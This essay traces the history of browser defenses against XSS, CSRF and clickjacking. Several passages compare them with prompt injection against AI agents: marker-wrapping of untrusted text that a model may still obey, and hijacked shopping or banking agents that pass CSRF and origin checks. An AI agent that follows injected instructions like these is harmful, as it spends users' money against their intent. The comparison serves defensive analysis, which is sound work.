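Browser makers could add defenses that covered every site at once, including sites whose owners did nothing. Microsoft built an XSS filter into Internet Explorer 8, released in March 2009, and Google added one to Chrome the following year. Sutton welcomed Microsoft's filter and hoped other browsers would follow, because relying on developers alone had clearly failed.

These filters looked for reflected XSS by comparing the browser's request with the site's response. If a piece of script in the page also appeared in the web address, the browser treated it as an attack and disabled it. This could not stop stored XSS, where the script comes from the site's database and is not in the visitor's request. It also failed when the site altered the text before returning it, because the two copies no longer matched.

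The filters could even make a site less safe. In 2010, Bates, Barth and Jackson found that existing filters were either too slow or easy to get around, and that some could create flaws in sites that had none. Internet Explorer's filter rewrote suspicious parts of a page, and an attacker could use the rewriting to produce a working script. Chrome used a better design by Bates and his colleagues, which blocked scripts without changing the page. But an attacker could copy one of the site's own security scripts into the address, and the filter would block that script as an injection.

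Microsoft announced in July 2018 that Edge would drop its XSS filter, and Google removed Chrome's in October 2019. Mozilla never shipped one in Firefox. The filters were widely deployed sooner than any other XSS defense, but their makers gave them up within about ten years. Their task was also easier than detecting prompt injection, because a browser could at least compare two exact pieces of text, while a prompt injection detector has to judge whether an ordinary English sentence is meant as an instruction.

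### Content Security Policy

Content Security Policy (CSP) was designed on the assumption that some injected text will get into the page. The site sends the browser a list of rules with the page, and the browser refuses to run any script the rules don't allow. Originally, a policy listed the domains scripts could come from and banned inline scripts, which are written directly into the page. Injected scripts are usually inline, so the ban would stop them even where a developer had forgotten to escape something. Later versions added other rules, including one against clickjacking.

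Researchers proposed a forerunner of Content Security Policy (CSP) in 2007, and Mozilla began leading work on CSP itself in 2009. Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, had experimental versions in 2011. By September 2016 all modern browsers supported at least part of CSP. That December, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes web standards, made the second version an official Recommendation, about seven years after Mozilla began its work.

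Browser support did little by itself, because CSP is opt-in and ordinary sites were full of inline scripts. Developers had to move or rewrite every inline script before switching on a useful policy. Many instead used a setting called `unsafe-inline`, which allows inline scripts again and removes most of the protection.

In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (2016), Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues at Google measured how poorly Content Security Policy (CSP) was working in practice. They searched the company's index of about 106 billion web addresses on roughly a billion host names. Only about 0.16 percent of the host names had a policy. Many of these policies were identical, since a single shop platform could put the same one on hundreds of thousands of addresses, so the researchers counted each distinct policy once, which left 26,011.

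An attacker who had found a place to inject text could easily bypass 94.72 percent of these policies. Among the 22,425 policies meant to stop XSS, the share was 94.68 percent, and 87.63 percent of the 22,425 allowed inline scripts without any further check.

Careful developers did better, but Weichselbaum and colleagues could still bypass 51.05 percent of the 2,437 policies that had none of the obvious mistakes, mostly through the lists of approved domains. An approved domain often hosts something an attacker can misuse, such as a service that returns a script containing any command included in the request. Of the 15 domains that policies approved most often, 14 had such a weakness. A typical policy approved 12 domains, and the researchers could bypass 94.8 percent of policies that long. They were promoting a replacement, which may have given them a reason to emphasize failures, but their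 automated checks looked for only a few kinds of weakness, so the true failure rate was probably higher.

Google had seen the problem in a part of Google Maps with 4 million monthly users. Its developers introduced a policy in February 2015 and had to make five major changes to it that year to keep the product working. The approved list grew to 15 long entries, and at least one of them still gave attackers a way in. In *Complex Security Policy*, Roth, Barron and colleagues used the Internet Archive to follow 10,000 highly ranked sites over the years and documented a similar long struggle. Some lists that seemed secure included expired or misspelled domain names.

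Weichselbaum and colleagues recommended using a nonce instead, a random value that the server generates each time it sends the page. The server puts the nonce in the policy and on each of its own script tags, and the browser runs only the scripts that carry it. An attacker who injects a script tag cannot guess the nonce. Another setting, `strict-dynamic`, lets a trusted script load other scripts without the policy having to list their sources. The Maps team, whose scripts already had nonces, switched to this system without rewriting anything and had not needed to change its policy since.

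A nonce doesn't help if the attacker's text lands inside a script that already has one. With `strict-dynamic`, an attacker can also succeed by controlling the address from which a trusted script loads another script. Developers still had to rewrite some inline code, such as commands attached to buttons. Weichselbaum and colleagues nevertheless expected nonces to stop attackers from exploiting a large majority of XSS bugs, based on hundreds of past bugs at Google.

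Developers of AI agents can similarly put random markers around untrusted text, but a language model processes the markers as part of its input and may still follow instructions inside them. Under a policy based only on nonces, by contrast, the browser refuses to run any script tag in the page's HTML that lacks the right nonce, whatever the script contains.

### Removing the unsafe operation

As sites moved more of their work into the browser, DOM-based XSS became a larger share of XSS flaws. It arises from browser functions that interpret text as HTML or as a script. The best known, `innerHTML`, replaces part of a page with whatever text it is given. An application may call such functions in thousands of places, and each call can be a flaw if an attacker controls the text.

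Trusted Types, which Google developed, let a site forbid this. According to MDN's *Trusted Types API*, the developer writes a policy, which is code that makes text safe, for instance by removing any scripts, and returns the result as a special kind of object. Once the site turns on enforcement through CSP, features such as `innerHTML` accept only these objects, and passing them ordinary text causes an error. A reviewer can then check the policy instead of every place where the application changes the page.

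Google has used Trusted Types internally since 2019 and found no DOM-based XSS in the applications it moved to the system, according to The Daily Swig's *Google checks rise of DOM XSS with Trusted Types*. In the same article, the security researcher Michał Bentkowski cautioned that a Trusted Types policy can still contain a mistake. Engineers at Mozilla worried that the system's "inherent complexity" would make it hard for smaller websites to adopt.

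That concern helps explain the Sanitizer API, a simpler tool that Firefox was the first browser to ship. Developers can use its `setHTML()` function in place of `innerHTML`. Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML* (2026) gives the example of a heading that contains a picture with a script attached. The function keeps the heading and removes the picture, and the developer doesn't have to write a policy.

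Developers had used separate cleaning programs for years, but these usually returned text, which the browser then had to interpret again. Attackers exploited cases where the browser interpreted the text differently from the cleaning program. *Why the Sanitizer API is just setHTML()* (Braun, 2025) explains that the new function avoids this by putting the cleaned content directly into the page, with "no ambiguous contexts".

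Browsers adopted the two tools very unevenly. Chrome and Edge have supported Trusted Types since May 2020 (Web Platform DX, *Trusted types*). Safari added them in version 26, and Wang (2025), in *Intent to ship*, announced that Firefox would turn them on in version 148. Firefox was therefore the last major browser to support them, five years and nine months after the first. The Sanitizer API spread faster once it was ready. Chrome added it two weeks after Firefox (Google, *Chrome 146*, 2026), and Edge 146 added it too. Safari did not yet have it when Firefox shipped it (Web Platform DX, *Sanitizer API*).

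| Browser | Trusted Types | Sanitizer API |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | May 19, 2020 (version 83) | March 10, 2026 (version 146) |
| Edge | May 21, 2020 (version 83) | March 2026 (version 146) |
| Safari | September 15, 2025 (version 26) | Not yet available in late February 2026 |
| Firefox | February 24, 2026 (version 148) | February 24, 2026 (version 148) |

The defenses that held up best worked without having to detect attacks. Automatic escaping turned a user's tags into plain text, nonces stopped unmarked scripts from running, and Trusted Types blocked the functions that turned text into code. But developers had to change each application to use them. Mozilla gives this as the reason CSP never protected most smaller sites, which would have needed significant design changes and continuous review by security experts.

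With the Sanitizer API, developers only have to replace one function with another, but they still have to find every use of the old one. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) describes work to remove that step by combining the Sanitizer API with Trusted Types, so that the browser cleans the text and the application's code can stay as it is. This work was still exploratory in the summer of 2026, more than 26 years after CERT asked developers to recode their pages.

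## Cross-site request forgery, from 1997 to today

Developers have had much more success against cross-site request forgery (CSRF) than against XSS. In 2007, by one expert's estimate, almost every web application was vulnerable to CSRF. Ten years later, security testers found the flaw in about one in twenty. Most of the improvement came because popular web frameworks, the ready-made code on which developers build sites, began to protect forms by default. Browser makers later tried to stop the attack on every site at once, but they mostly failed because their change broke too many legitimate logins.

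### One forged payment

Suppose a customer logs in to her bank in the morning, and the bank gives her browser a login cookie. In the afternoon, still logged in, she opens an attacker's page. The page contains a form addressed to the bank, like the one Filippo Valsorda describes in *Cross-Site Request Forgery*. Its hidden fields name a payee and an amount. The attack takes three steps:

1. A script on the attacker's page submits the form as soon as the page loads.
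2. Because the request is going to the bank, the browser attaches the bank's cookie.
3. The bank receives a valid cookie and a complete payment order, so it sends the money.

The same-origin policy does not stop this attack, as Zeller and Felten (2008) explain in *Cross-Site Request Forgeries*. It only keeps the attacker's page from reading the bank's reply, and the bank makes the payment either way. The cookie identifies the browser that sent the request but does not show whether the customer wanted to send it.

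Some sites make the attack easier by accepting orders through a plain web address. The attacker can use that address as the source of a picture, and a visitor's browser will request it when it tries to load the picture. This requires no script, so visitors who have turned off JavaScript are still exposed.

Browsers behave this way mainly because they always have. According to Valsorda, withholding cookies from such requests would break legitimate services, especially single sign-on, which lets people log in to one site with an account from another.

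### A forgotten rule and a new name, 1997–2001

*HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Kristol and Montulli, 1997), an early standard for cookies, already had a rule against some forms of cross-site request forgery. It distinguished requests whose address the user could check beforehand, such as those made by clicking a link, from requests the browser makes automatically, such as those for pictures. When a page from one domain caused an automatic request to another, the browser was not supposed to start or continue a session there. Kristol and Montulli were thinking mostly about privacy, but they added that such sessions "could also be a security problem". They allowed browser makers to offer an override, provided it was off by default.

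Browser makers did not enforce the rule, and security people forgot it. In January 2007, Robert presented an FAQ about CSRF, which included the question of who had discovered it (*Announcement*, 2007). A reader told him about the 1997 passage, and he replied that he had not seen it.

Engineers at Digital Creations rediscovered the problem in May 2000 while investigating a flaw in Zope, their software for building websites. They called it a "client side trojan". *ClientSideTrojan*, a page on Zope's website, describes a form that submits itself to a company's administration page and deletes the company's main web server. The engineers had tested the attack on a Netscape server and some webmail services. They wrote that the web had ways to check who a user was and what that user was allowed to do, but no way to verify intent.

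They concluded that there probably wasn't a "solution", only ways to reduce the risk, such as logging out quickly or being able to undo changes. Others were equally pessimistic. In *The trouble with redirects*, Corbet (2000) told readers of the Linux news site LWN that the problem was "buried pretty deeply in the structure of the web". In *"ClientSideTrojan" bug*, Sitaker (2000) recognized it as a confused-deputy problem and suggested fixes for several versions of the attack, but had no clear answer to an innocent-looking form that the visitor submits by choice.

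People now say similar things about prompt injection, for a similar reason. When a shopping agent orders the wrong kettle, the store can confirm whose account the agent is using but not whether the customer wanted that kettle.

The pessimists were proved wrong about CSRF within 13 months. On June 15, 2001, Peter Watkins answered a Bugtraq post about message boards where a picture could make everyone who viewed it post a message. His answer, *Cross-Site Request Forgeries* (Peter W, 2001), gave the attack its lasting name and suggested pronouncing the abbreviation "sea surf". He explained that the application receiving the request had to check it, because even if the message board filtered pictures, an attacker could put the same request in an email or on any other site.

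Watkins proposed that the application put a secret, one-time code in its own form and refuse any request without it. The code shows that the request came through the site's own form, which was enough for most sites, but it does not establish what the user intended.

### Seven years of neglect

Hardly anyone acted on the proposal at first. In September 2001 the Zope developers still had not fixed the flaw they had publicized 16 months earlier. *Addressing client-side trojan problem* (Manheimer, 2001) quotes a message from one of them, Shane Hathaway, who said this was "because it's not well understood". Watkins had taken courses on expensive, widely used development frameworks. None of them taught how to prevent the attack, and the easy way of handling requests that they did teach was vulnerable to it.

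At the end of 2004, Thomas Schreiber published a paper that renamed the attack "session riding," and he complained that security people were ignoring it. For example, it was not on OWASP's list of the ten most serious risks to web applications. On a web security mailing list, Sverre Huseby agreed that an enormous number of sites were vulnerable. Shiflett (2005) also agreed in *Session Riding* and considered CSRF one of the most dangerous attacks on web applications, but objected to the new name because having several names would make the attack harder to understand.

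Little had changed by 2008, when Zeller and Felten looked at about ten popular websites and found serious flaws in four: ING Direct, The New York Times, YouTube and MetaFilter. At ING Direct, a bank with 4.1 million customers, a malicious page could open a checking account in the victim's name, add the attacker as a payee and transfer the victim's savings. The bank's encryption didn't prevent this, because the requests came from the customer's own browser.

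The flaw at The New York Times was in a feature for emailing an article to a friend. A malicious page could make a reader's browser send the attacker an article in a message that included the reader's email address. Zeller and Felten reported this in September 2007, and the newspaper took up to a year to fix it.

They called CSRF simple to diagnose, exploit and fix, and said it persisted because developers did not know about it. A search of a large library of computing papers returned 72 results for cross-site scripting (XSS) and four for CSRF. Some developers may also have thought that their XSS defenses would stop CSRF. Those defenses don't, because the hostile code is on another site, where the bank's filters can't remove it.

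The lack of known victims probably made CSRF easier to ignore. *Robust Defenses for Cross-Site Request Forgery* (Barth, Jackson and Mitchell, 2008) repeats a story that an attacker took over David Airey's web domain through a CSRF flaw in Gmail, but a footnote adds that Airey later repudiated the incident.

### Secret tokens in every form

Watkins's secret code, usually called a "token", became the standard defense. When the bank sends the customer its payment form, it includes a long random value in a hidden field. When the form comes back, the bank checks that the value is correct. This lets the bank reject forged requests, because an attacker can copy every other part of the form but not the customer's token. The same-origin policy stops the attacker's page from reading the token in the bank's page.

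Developers had trouble getting the details right. Many sites used the same token for a whole visit because a token that works only once can break the browser's "back" button. NoForge, a tool that Barth and colleagues examined, added the token to every link on a page. If a user followed a link to another site, that site received the token and could forge requests with it.

Developers also tended to forget to protect the login form, because a visitor who has not logged in has no session to connect a token to. Barth and colleagues showed that an attacker could secretly log the victim in to the attacker's account. A search engine would save the victim's searches where the attacker could read them. On PayPal, a victim could unknowingly add a credit card to the attacker's account.

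The biggest problem was that developers had to protect every form themselves. David Grudl, the creator of the Nette framework, recalls in *A Quarter Century of CSRF. Now the Browser Finally Handles It* that a single form without a token left a site vulnerable. Frameworks solved this by adding and checking tokens automatically. Ruby on Rails turned the protection on by default for new applications in version 2.0, in December 2007, and Django did so in version 1.2, in May 2010. Watkins's idea became a default in Rails six and a half years after his post, and neither framework needed any change to the browser.

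CSRF tokens would not stop a hijacked AI agent. An agent that pays bills through the bank's website opens the real payment form, which contains the token, and submits it as the customer would.

### Asking the browser where a request came from

A site wouldn't need tokens if the browser reliably reported which page had started each request. Browsers already came close by sending that page's address in the Referer header (the misspelling is part of the web's standards). Watkins called checking this header "the 90% solution".

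The difficulty was what to do when the header was missing. If the bank accepted such requests, an attacker could make the browser leave the header out. If it rejected them, it would turn away real customers whose browsers or networks removed the header for privacy.

Barth and colleagues measured how many customers that would be. In April 2008 they bought 283,945 ad views from two advertising networks, spending $100 on each network. Each ad made the viewer's browser send both encrypted and unencrypted requests to the researchers' servers. The Referer header was missing or wrong for roughly 3 to 11 percent of viewers on unencrypted connections, but for only 0.05 to 0.22 percent on encrypted ones.

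The gap suggested that equipment on company networks was removing the header, which companies worried would reveal the addresses of internal pages. Such equipment usually can't alter encrypted traffic, so an encrypted site could require the header, but most of the web was not encrypted in 2008. Barth later wrote that people who ran large sites had told him they could not accept excluding 3 percent of potential customers.

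Barth and colleagues proposed a new header, Origin, that would name the site a request came from but not the full address of the page. Browsers would send it only with requests that submit data, so following a link would not reveal the site. A browser that had to hide the origin would send "null", so an attacker could not pass off a new browser as an old one that lacked the header. The change to WebKit, Safari's engine, took eight lines of code. But Valsorda notes that some browsers from before 2020 did not send Origin with submitted forms, so sites could not rely on it until about 12 years after the proposal.

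Neither header helps when the hostile content is inside the trusted site. Watkins gave the example of a malicious email read on a webmail site. If the email contains an image whose URL deletes mail, the request comes from the webmail site itself. This is the form of CSRF closest to indirect prompt injection.

### SameSite cookies and the default that failed

Browsers could also withhold the cookie. In March 2016, a Google engineer announced that Chrome would soon support a new cookie label, `SameSite` (West, 2016). If a site labels its login cookie `Strict`, the browser never sends it with a request that another site started. `Lax` makes an exception for ordinary links, so someone who follows a link to the site arrives logged in. Either setting stops the forged payment, because the bank receives the order without a cookie.

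West had tried to ship an earlier version a year before. Other engineers' questions led him to separate the two settings. He expected few sites to use `Strict` immediately because they would have to reorganize their logins around two cookies. He described the feature as an additional layer of defense. Alex Russell, another Chrome engineer, called it a good example of "how to retrofit an existing system that appears hopelessly broken".

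The label protected only sites whose developers added it. In 2019 Google decided to reverse this, so that Chrome would treat every unlabeled cookie as `Lax`. A site that needed its cookies in requests from other sites would have to label them `None` and use encryption. Chromium's *Launch Timeline* records how slowly and carefully Google introduced the change:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2019 | Google turns the new default on for half the users of Chrome's early test versions |
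| February 4, 2020 | Google releases Chrome 80 with the new default still off |
| Week of February 17 | A small group of ordinary users gets it |
| March 2 and 9 | Google extends it to more users |
| April 3 | Google withdraws it because of COVID-19 |
| July 14 | Google starts again, alongside the release of Chrome 84 |
| August 11 | Google sets the target to all users of Chrome 80 and later |

Google withdrew the SameSite changes in April as a precaution, to keep websites providing essential services stable early in the pandemic (Schuh, 2020, *Resuming SameSite Cookie Changes in July*). Many of those sites had not labeled their cookies, and a broken login page would have done more harm than usual.

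Google also made an exception that weakened the default. In some single sign-on systems, a site gives the visitor a cookie, sends the visitor to another company's login page, and needs the cookie back when that page submits a form to the site. A strict default would break these logins, so Chrome still sent an unlabeled cookie with forms from other sites for the first two minutes after the site set it. An attacker who can cause the site to issue a new login cookie then has two minutes to forge a request. In 2019 Google said it would remove the exception at some point.

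Mozilla tried to follow by turning on the new default in Firefox 96, released in January 2022, according to *Enable sameSite=lax by default*, an entry that a developer named baku opened in Mozilla's bug tracker. Engineers soon reversed the change except in early test versions, and eventually closed the entry as "WONTFIX", the tracker's label for work that Mozilla does not intend to do. One developer complained there that he had lost two days to the change, which broke his testing tools but not his public site. A later comment confirmed that Firefox still treated unlabeled cookies as `None` and that Mozilla had no plans to try again in 2025.

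Frederik Braun of Mozilla explained in a comment quoted by Willison (2024) that the default broke many websites without the two-minute exception, but that the exception still allowed many of the attacks the default was meant to prevent. Browser engineers also had trouble diagnosing the breakage, because the faulty code was on the sites' own servers. Mozilla put its effort into Total Cookie Protection, which keeps a separate set of cookies for each site a person visits. Braun considered it better for security and privacy.

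Valsorda concluded in 2025 that the introduction of `Lax` by default had "mostly failed" and that the defaults browsers used were not effective defenses against CSRF. This slightly understates the protection in Chrome, where a forged form would fail against a customer whose login cookie is hours old. But a site owner can't depend on a protection that is missing from Firefox and that doesn't apply in Chrome for the first two minutes after every login.

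### How frameworks got there first

CSRF had become much less common before Google announced the new default. In November 2017, OWASP (2017) removed it from its Top 10, which had also left it out in 2004. Testers had found it in only 5 percent of applications, which OWASP attributed to the defenses included in many frameworks. Andrew van der Stock, who led that edition, wrote in OWASP's announcement that with a modern framework, "you're pretty much covered without doing anything". He did not yet see the same happening to XSS.

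In *OWASP Top 10 2007-2017*, Willison concluded that "Defaults really do matter". The timing supports crediting frameworks rather than SameSite cookies. In November 2017 those cookies were only 18 months old and opt-in, and Firefox did not support them until the following year.

The size of the decline is less certain. The 5 percent figure came from 23 datasets covering more than 114,000 applications. Security companies supplied most of the data, and their clients probably take more care than the average site owner. Van der Stock estimated that about 100 percent of applications were vulnerable in 2007, when he added CSRF to the list, but he acknowledged that there was no data for it at the time.

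Frameworks were also less consistent than his account suggests. Likaj, Khodayari and Pellegrino, in *Where We Stand (or Fall)*, reviewed 44 popular frameworks in five programming languages in 2021:

- 11 had a defense against CSRF that was on by default.
- 17 had one that developers needed to turn on.
- 16 had none built in, though the instructions for 11 of these recommended a separate library.

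Likaj and colleagues found 157 security risks in the defenses, 17 of which an attacker could exploit directly. Three frameworks had flaws that let an attacker bypass the defense completely. The number of CSRF flaws reported each year was also rising steeply, they noted, though that need not mean a larger share of applications was vulnerable. 33 of the 44 frameworks still left CSRF protection to developers, 20 years after Watkins described the fix.

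### A check that needs no token

The latest defense again relies on information from the browser about where a request came from. In 2019, browsers began adding a group of request headers called Fetch Metadata. The most important one, `Sec-Fetch-Site`, shows whether a request came from the same origin, another part of the same site, a different site, or directly from the user, such as through a bookmark. Scripts on a page can't change it. Safari was the last major browser to add these headers, in version 16.4 in March 2023.

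Valsorda used this header to design a check for the programming language Go, whose developers included it in Go 1.25, released in August 2025. The server applies these rules in order:

1. Allow requests that only fetch information, since by convention these don't change anything.
2. Allow requests from any origin that the developer has listed as trusted.
3. If `Sec-Fetch-Site` is present, allow the request if it came from the same origin or directly from the user, and reject it otherwise.
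4. If both `Sec-Fetch-Site` and Origin are missing, allow the request. No recent browser would have sent it, and other programs don't have the victim's cookies.
5. In the remaining cases, allow the request only if its Origin matches the address it was sent to.

The third rule stops the forged payment because the browser reports that the order came from a different site. The developer doesn't have to add anything to the form. Sites that change data in response to a plain link remain exposed, because the first rule lets those requests through. The protection also has a gap in browsers from before 2023, when an unencrypted page sends a request to an encrypted one. Valsorda considers this minor because people with such old browsers probably have worse security problems.

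This works because the bank only needs to know which site started the request, and the browser can identify that site with certainty. An online store could not use the same check on a shopping agent. The order would come from the agent with the same header whether the customer asked for the kettle or a reviewer planted the instruction to buy it.

Frameworks are now replacing their tokens. Willison (2025) reported in *A modern approach to preventing CSRF in Go* that by October 2025, browsers accounting for about 94 percent of global use sent the header. He had followed CSRF since 2005 and welcomed an alternative to hidden form fields. His data publishing tool, Datasette, has since switched to the new check, as described in *CSRF protection is now header-based*. Grudl waited for Safari to support the new headers before moving Nette to them, and he kept a special cookie as a fallback for older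 iPhones and iPads.

Ruby on Rails, one of the first frameworks to make tokens a default, announced in December 2025 that new applications built with version 8.2 would rely on the header alone (Ruby on Rails, 2025). Rails is stricter than Go and rejects any request it checks that lacks a valid header. Existing applications can keep tokens as a fallback for visitors with older browsers.

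## Clickjacking, from 2002 to today

Clickjacking gets past the tokens and header checks that stop CSRF, because the visitor clicks a real button on the real site. Even so, browser makers shipped a defense sooner after the attack was named than they did for XSS or CSRF. It was named in September 2008, Internet Explorer had a protection by March 2009, and every major browser had it by September 2010. But little had happened in the six years after Mozilla rejected a report of the problem in 2002, so most of the delay came before the attack had a name.

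### One click, two pages

A frame is an area of a web page that displays another page, such as a map or an advertisement. Suppose a customer has logged in to an online shop that sells things with a single click, and then opens an attacker's page with a game on it. The attacker's page loads the shop's page in a frame, and the browser attaches the customer's cookie as usual. The attacker makes the frame transparent and lays it over the game, with the shop's "buy" button on top of the game's "start" button. The customer sees only the game and clicks "start", but because the frame is on top, the browser delivers the click to the shop's page and she buys something without knowing it.

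The frame can be partly visible. In an example from Microsoft's *IE8 Security Part VII* (2009), the attacker leaves part of a shop's page showing but covers its picture of a laptop with a picture of a cat.

A CSRF token doesn't help, because the shop itself sent the page in the frame, with a valid token in its form, and the attacker never needs to read the token. The order also comes from the shop's own page, so the Origin and `Sec-Fetch-Site` headers look correct. A site could ask for a password before every action, but Michal Zalewski (2008) of Google considered that impractical for actions such as adding a friend or deleting an email.

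### Rejected in 2002, named in 2008

In June 2002, Jesse Ruderman complained to Mozilla that its browser gave framed pages a transparent background by default, so a malicious page could mix its own content with another site's. In the discussion under his report, *iframe content background defaults to transparent*, he pointed out that a click in a framed Amazon page could spend the visitor's money. He suggested that the browser gray out a partly covered frame and ignore clicks on it.

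Robert O'Callahan, the developer responsible, replied that attackers could already put things in front of a frame, so transparency added no new danger. He was also reluctant to stop pages from covering frames, because many sites had menus that dropped down over framed ads, and Mozilla had received many complaints when the menus didn't work. Another developer asked for an example exploit. Mozilla closed the report as invalid.

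O'Callahan had a point about the background. An attacker can make a whole frame transparent, including its text, so the default background Ruderman wanted would not have stopped the later attacks. But Ruderman was right about the larger danger, and he warned that it would be harder to fix once sites relied on the browser's behavior.

Robert Hansen and Jeremiah Grossman came across the technique around early 2007. Grossman said in CGISecurity's *Jeremiah Grossman provides more details on clickjacking attack* (2008) that they returned to it the following year, when it proved useful in other research. According to CBS News, they coined the name "clickjacking" in a September 2008 white paper. They had planned a talk at an OWASP conference that month, but one of their demonstrations exploited a previously unknown flaw in an Adobe product, and they withdrew the talk after Adobe asked for time to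 fix it. Grossman told Dark Reading, in *Disclosure of major new web clickjacking threat gets deferred* (2008), that he was surprised Adobe took responsibility for what he considered a browser problem.

On October 7, a developer published a working example, *Malicious camera spying using ClickJacking* (2008). Visitors played a short game, and their clicks gave the page access to their webcam and microphone through the settings of Flash, Adobe's plug-in for games and video. Adobe quickly changed its settings pages to prevent this.

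The working example probably made much of the difference. When Mozilla's developers asked for an exploit in 2002, Ruderman could only describe a scam involving a $5 donation. Six years later, anyone could see a game turn on a webcam. The canceled talk also attracted so much press coverage that the Pwnie Awards, a set of satirical security prizes, nominated clickjacking as the most over-hyped bug of 2009. And people had more to lose by then, since one click on a social network or webmail site could do real damage.

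Browser makers don't seem to have been responding to known victims. Grossman suspected that some advertising fraudsters had used clickjacking, but he wasn't sure. Browser makers therefore acted before any wave of attacks, whereas in David C's history of SQL injection, breaches came first.

### Frame busting

Site owners already had a partial remedy in frame-busting scripts, which check whether their page is the outermost one in the browser window. If it isn't, the script loads its page in the whole window, replacing the attacker's page.

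In *Busting Frame Busting*, Rydstedt, Bursztein and colleagues (2010) studied how the top 500 sites in Alexa's traffic ranking used frame-busting scripts. They framed each site's pages in a simulated browser and traced the code that tried to break out, looking at login and password pages as well as front pages. They found frame busting on 14 percent of the 500 sites, 37 percent of the top 100 and 60 percent of the top 10, and they could get around all of it.

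Some attacks stopped the script from moving the window. An attacker could put the shop's page inside two nested frames, and browsers would then block a common version of the move as a security violation. Or the attacker's page could make the browser show the prompt "Do you want to exit PayPal?", and most people would probably choose to stay.

Other methods disabled the script, sometimes using browser features meant to improve security. Attackers could make the XSS filters in Internet Explorer 8 and Chrome block a site's own scripts, including its frame-busting script. Chrome also had a new setting that let a page disable scripts in a frame while the visitor stayed logged in.

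Developers also made mistakes. US Bank let its own sites frame its pages by checking for "usbank" in the domain name, but this also let the Norwegian State Housing Bank (husbanken.no) and the Bank of Moscow (rusbank.org) frame them. Only one site in the study protected its mobile version, although an attacker could frame mobile pages in a desktop browser.

Rydstedt and colleagues proposed a safer script that hides the page until it confirms that the page is not in a frame. If an attacker disables the script, the visitor sees nothing to click. The researchers recommended the script only until a browser-based defense was in wide use, and did not claim that it was secure.

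### Why Microsoft chose an opt-in header

Hansen said in Computerworld's *FAQ* that only browser makers could fix clickjacking on a large scale. On September 25, 2008, Zalewski sent a web standards mailing list five proposals for how they might do it. The simplest was a header that would let a site refuse to appear in other sites' frames. He preferred an automatic defense: the browser would ignore clicks on a frame from another site while anything covered it, and for up to about a second afterward. Ruderman had suggested nearly the same thing in 2002.

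Zalewski distrusted opt-in protection because site owners would have to apply it correctly everywhere, and their record with XSS and CSRF was poor. In *Dealing with UI redress vulnerabilities inherent to the current web* (2008), he wrote that an automatic defense would at worst break a page that didn't need it, which the owner could easily fix by switching the defense off. With opt-in protection, the owner of a large site could forget one page out of thousands, and that page would stay vulnerable.

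The people who would have to ship the defense disagreed. O'Callahan wrote that he would be much more comfortable adding the header to the next version of Firefox, because the header was simpler and would take less time to analyze and specify. Maciej Stachowiak, who helped decide what went into Apple's Safari, agreed with him.

Microsoft built a prototype of an automatic defense, then rejected the idea. Kymberlee Price, who worked on Internet Explorer's security, describes the prototype in *Birth of a Security Feature* (2009). When the cursor moved over a link or button, the browser showed which site the click would go to and blocked the click for five seconds. Price's team thought this was too great a burden for such a narrow attack, especially as attackers had simpler ways to attack a site without CSRF protection. Security researchers also told the team that every opt-out design had serious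 compatibility and usability problems.

On January 27, 2009, Microsoft announced the X-Frame-Options header for Internet Explorer 8. A page sent with the value `DENY` never appears in a frame. A page sent with `SAMEORIGIN` appears in a frame only when the outermost page comes from the same origin. The customer who opened the game would see an error message instead of the shop's page.

### The other browsers, and a late standard

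Microsoft had invited other browser makers to a conference call in December 2008, but Mozilla missed it because of a mix-up over the details. Gerv, a Mozilla developer, then objected that the new rule belonged in CSP, which Mozilla was designing. Eric Lawrence, who had announced the header for Microsoft, replied that CSP was still changing and that Microsoft could not delay Internet Explorer 8 for it.

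WebKit, Safari's engine, supported the X-Frame-Options header within three months. Adam Barth requested it on February 11, writing in *Implement X-Frame-Options* (2009) that it "certainly does more good than harm". Another developer had added support by April 12 without remembering the request.

Mozilla took longer to add the header. Giorgio Maone, who makes the security extension NoScript, requested it in *X-FRAME-OPTIONS header against "UI Redressing" AKA Clickjacking* the day after Microsoft released its test version. He added it to NoScript within days, but Firefox didn't support it until version 3.6.9, in September 2010. By then Safari, Chrome and Opera all did.

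The Internet Engineering Task Force published Ross and Gondrom's *HTTP Header Field X-Frame-Options* (2013) four years and eight months after Microsoft's announcement. The document described what browsers already did, including their differences, and named a future replacement for the header in CSP.

That replacement, `frame-ancestors`, lets a site list several other sites that may frame its pages, and the browser checks every page in a chain of frames. Early drafts of CSP included it, but CSP's designers left it out of the first version because it was "substantially different in character" from the other rules. WebKit's developers at first declined to add it, writing in *CSP frame-ancestors is missing* that having two mechanisms was "kind of silly". They added it after Daniel Bates (2016) requested it.

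According to CentralCSP's *X-Frame-Options vs frame-ancestors, which clickjacking control to use*, every browser still enforces the old header despite these plans, and in January 2025 the editors of the HTML standard removed the word "legacy" from its description. The overlap between the old and new controls has caused some confusion. Calzavara and Rabitti (2020), in *A tale of two headers*, found that 10 percent of the distinct framing policies they collected were inconsistent, and most of these left users of at least one browser unprotected.

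### What made it quick

A site owner could turn on X-Frame-Options with one line in the server's settings, without rewriting inline scripts, as CSP required, or adding a token to every form. Browser makers also took little risk, because sites that didn't send the header worked as before. Google and Mozilla took more risk when they changed how browsers treated every unlabeled cookie, because that change could break existing sites.

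The browser's task was also easy. It can always detect whether a page is in a frame and which site supplied the page around it, so it doesn't have to determine whether the surrounding page is deceptive.

Shipping before there was a standard brought protection years sooner, but it also entrenched a mistake. In January 2009, a Mozilla developer noticed that `SAMEORIGIN` checked only the outermost page and ignored any frames in between, which he thought was "half-baked". Mozilla copied the behavior anyway, because Internet Explorer had the only implementation to follow. Three years later, Lekies, Heiderich and colleagues (2012), in *On the fragility and limitations of current Browser-provided Clickjacking protection schemes*, used this gap to attack Google+ through Google's image search, which displayed other people's pages in a frame on Google's own domain. Browsers now check the whole chain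 of frames for `SAMEORIGIN`.

How long the defense took depends on the starting date. The first finished browser with a defense came out about six months after clickjacking was named, but six years and nine months after Ruderman's report. The longer interval is about the same as the time between the naming of CSRF and the default protection in Rails.

### Slow adoption by websites

Sites adopted the header much more slowly than browsers did. Jason Lam, who teaches web security at the SANS Institute, counted the sites that sent it in 2009 and was surprised by how few did. Mozilla's *On the X-Frame-Options Security Header* gives a later figure from the security company Veracode.

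| Date | Sites examined | Sites sending X-Frame-Options | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2009 | Top 10,000 | 4 (0.04%) | Lam |
| June 2010 | Top 500 | 3 (0.6%) | Rydstedt and colleagues |
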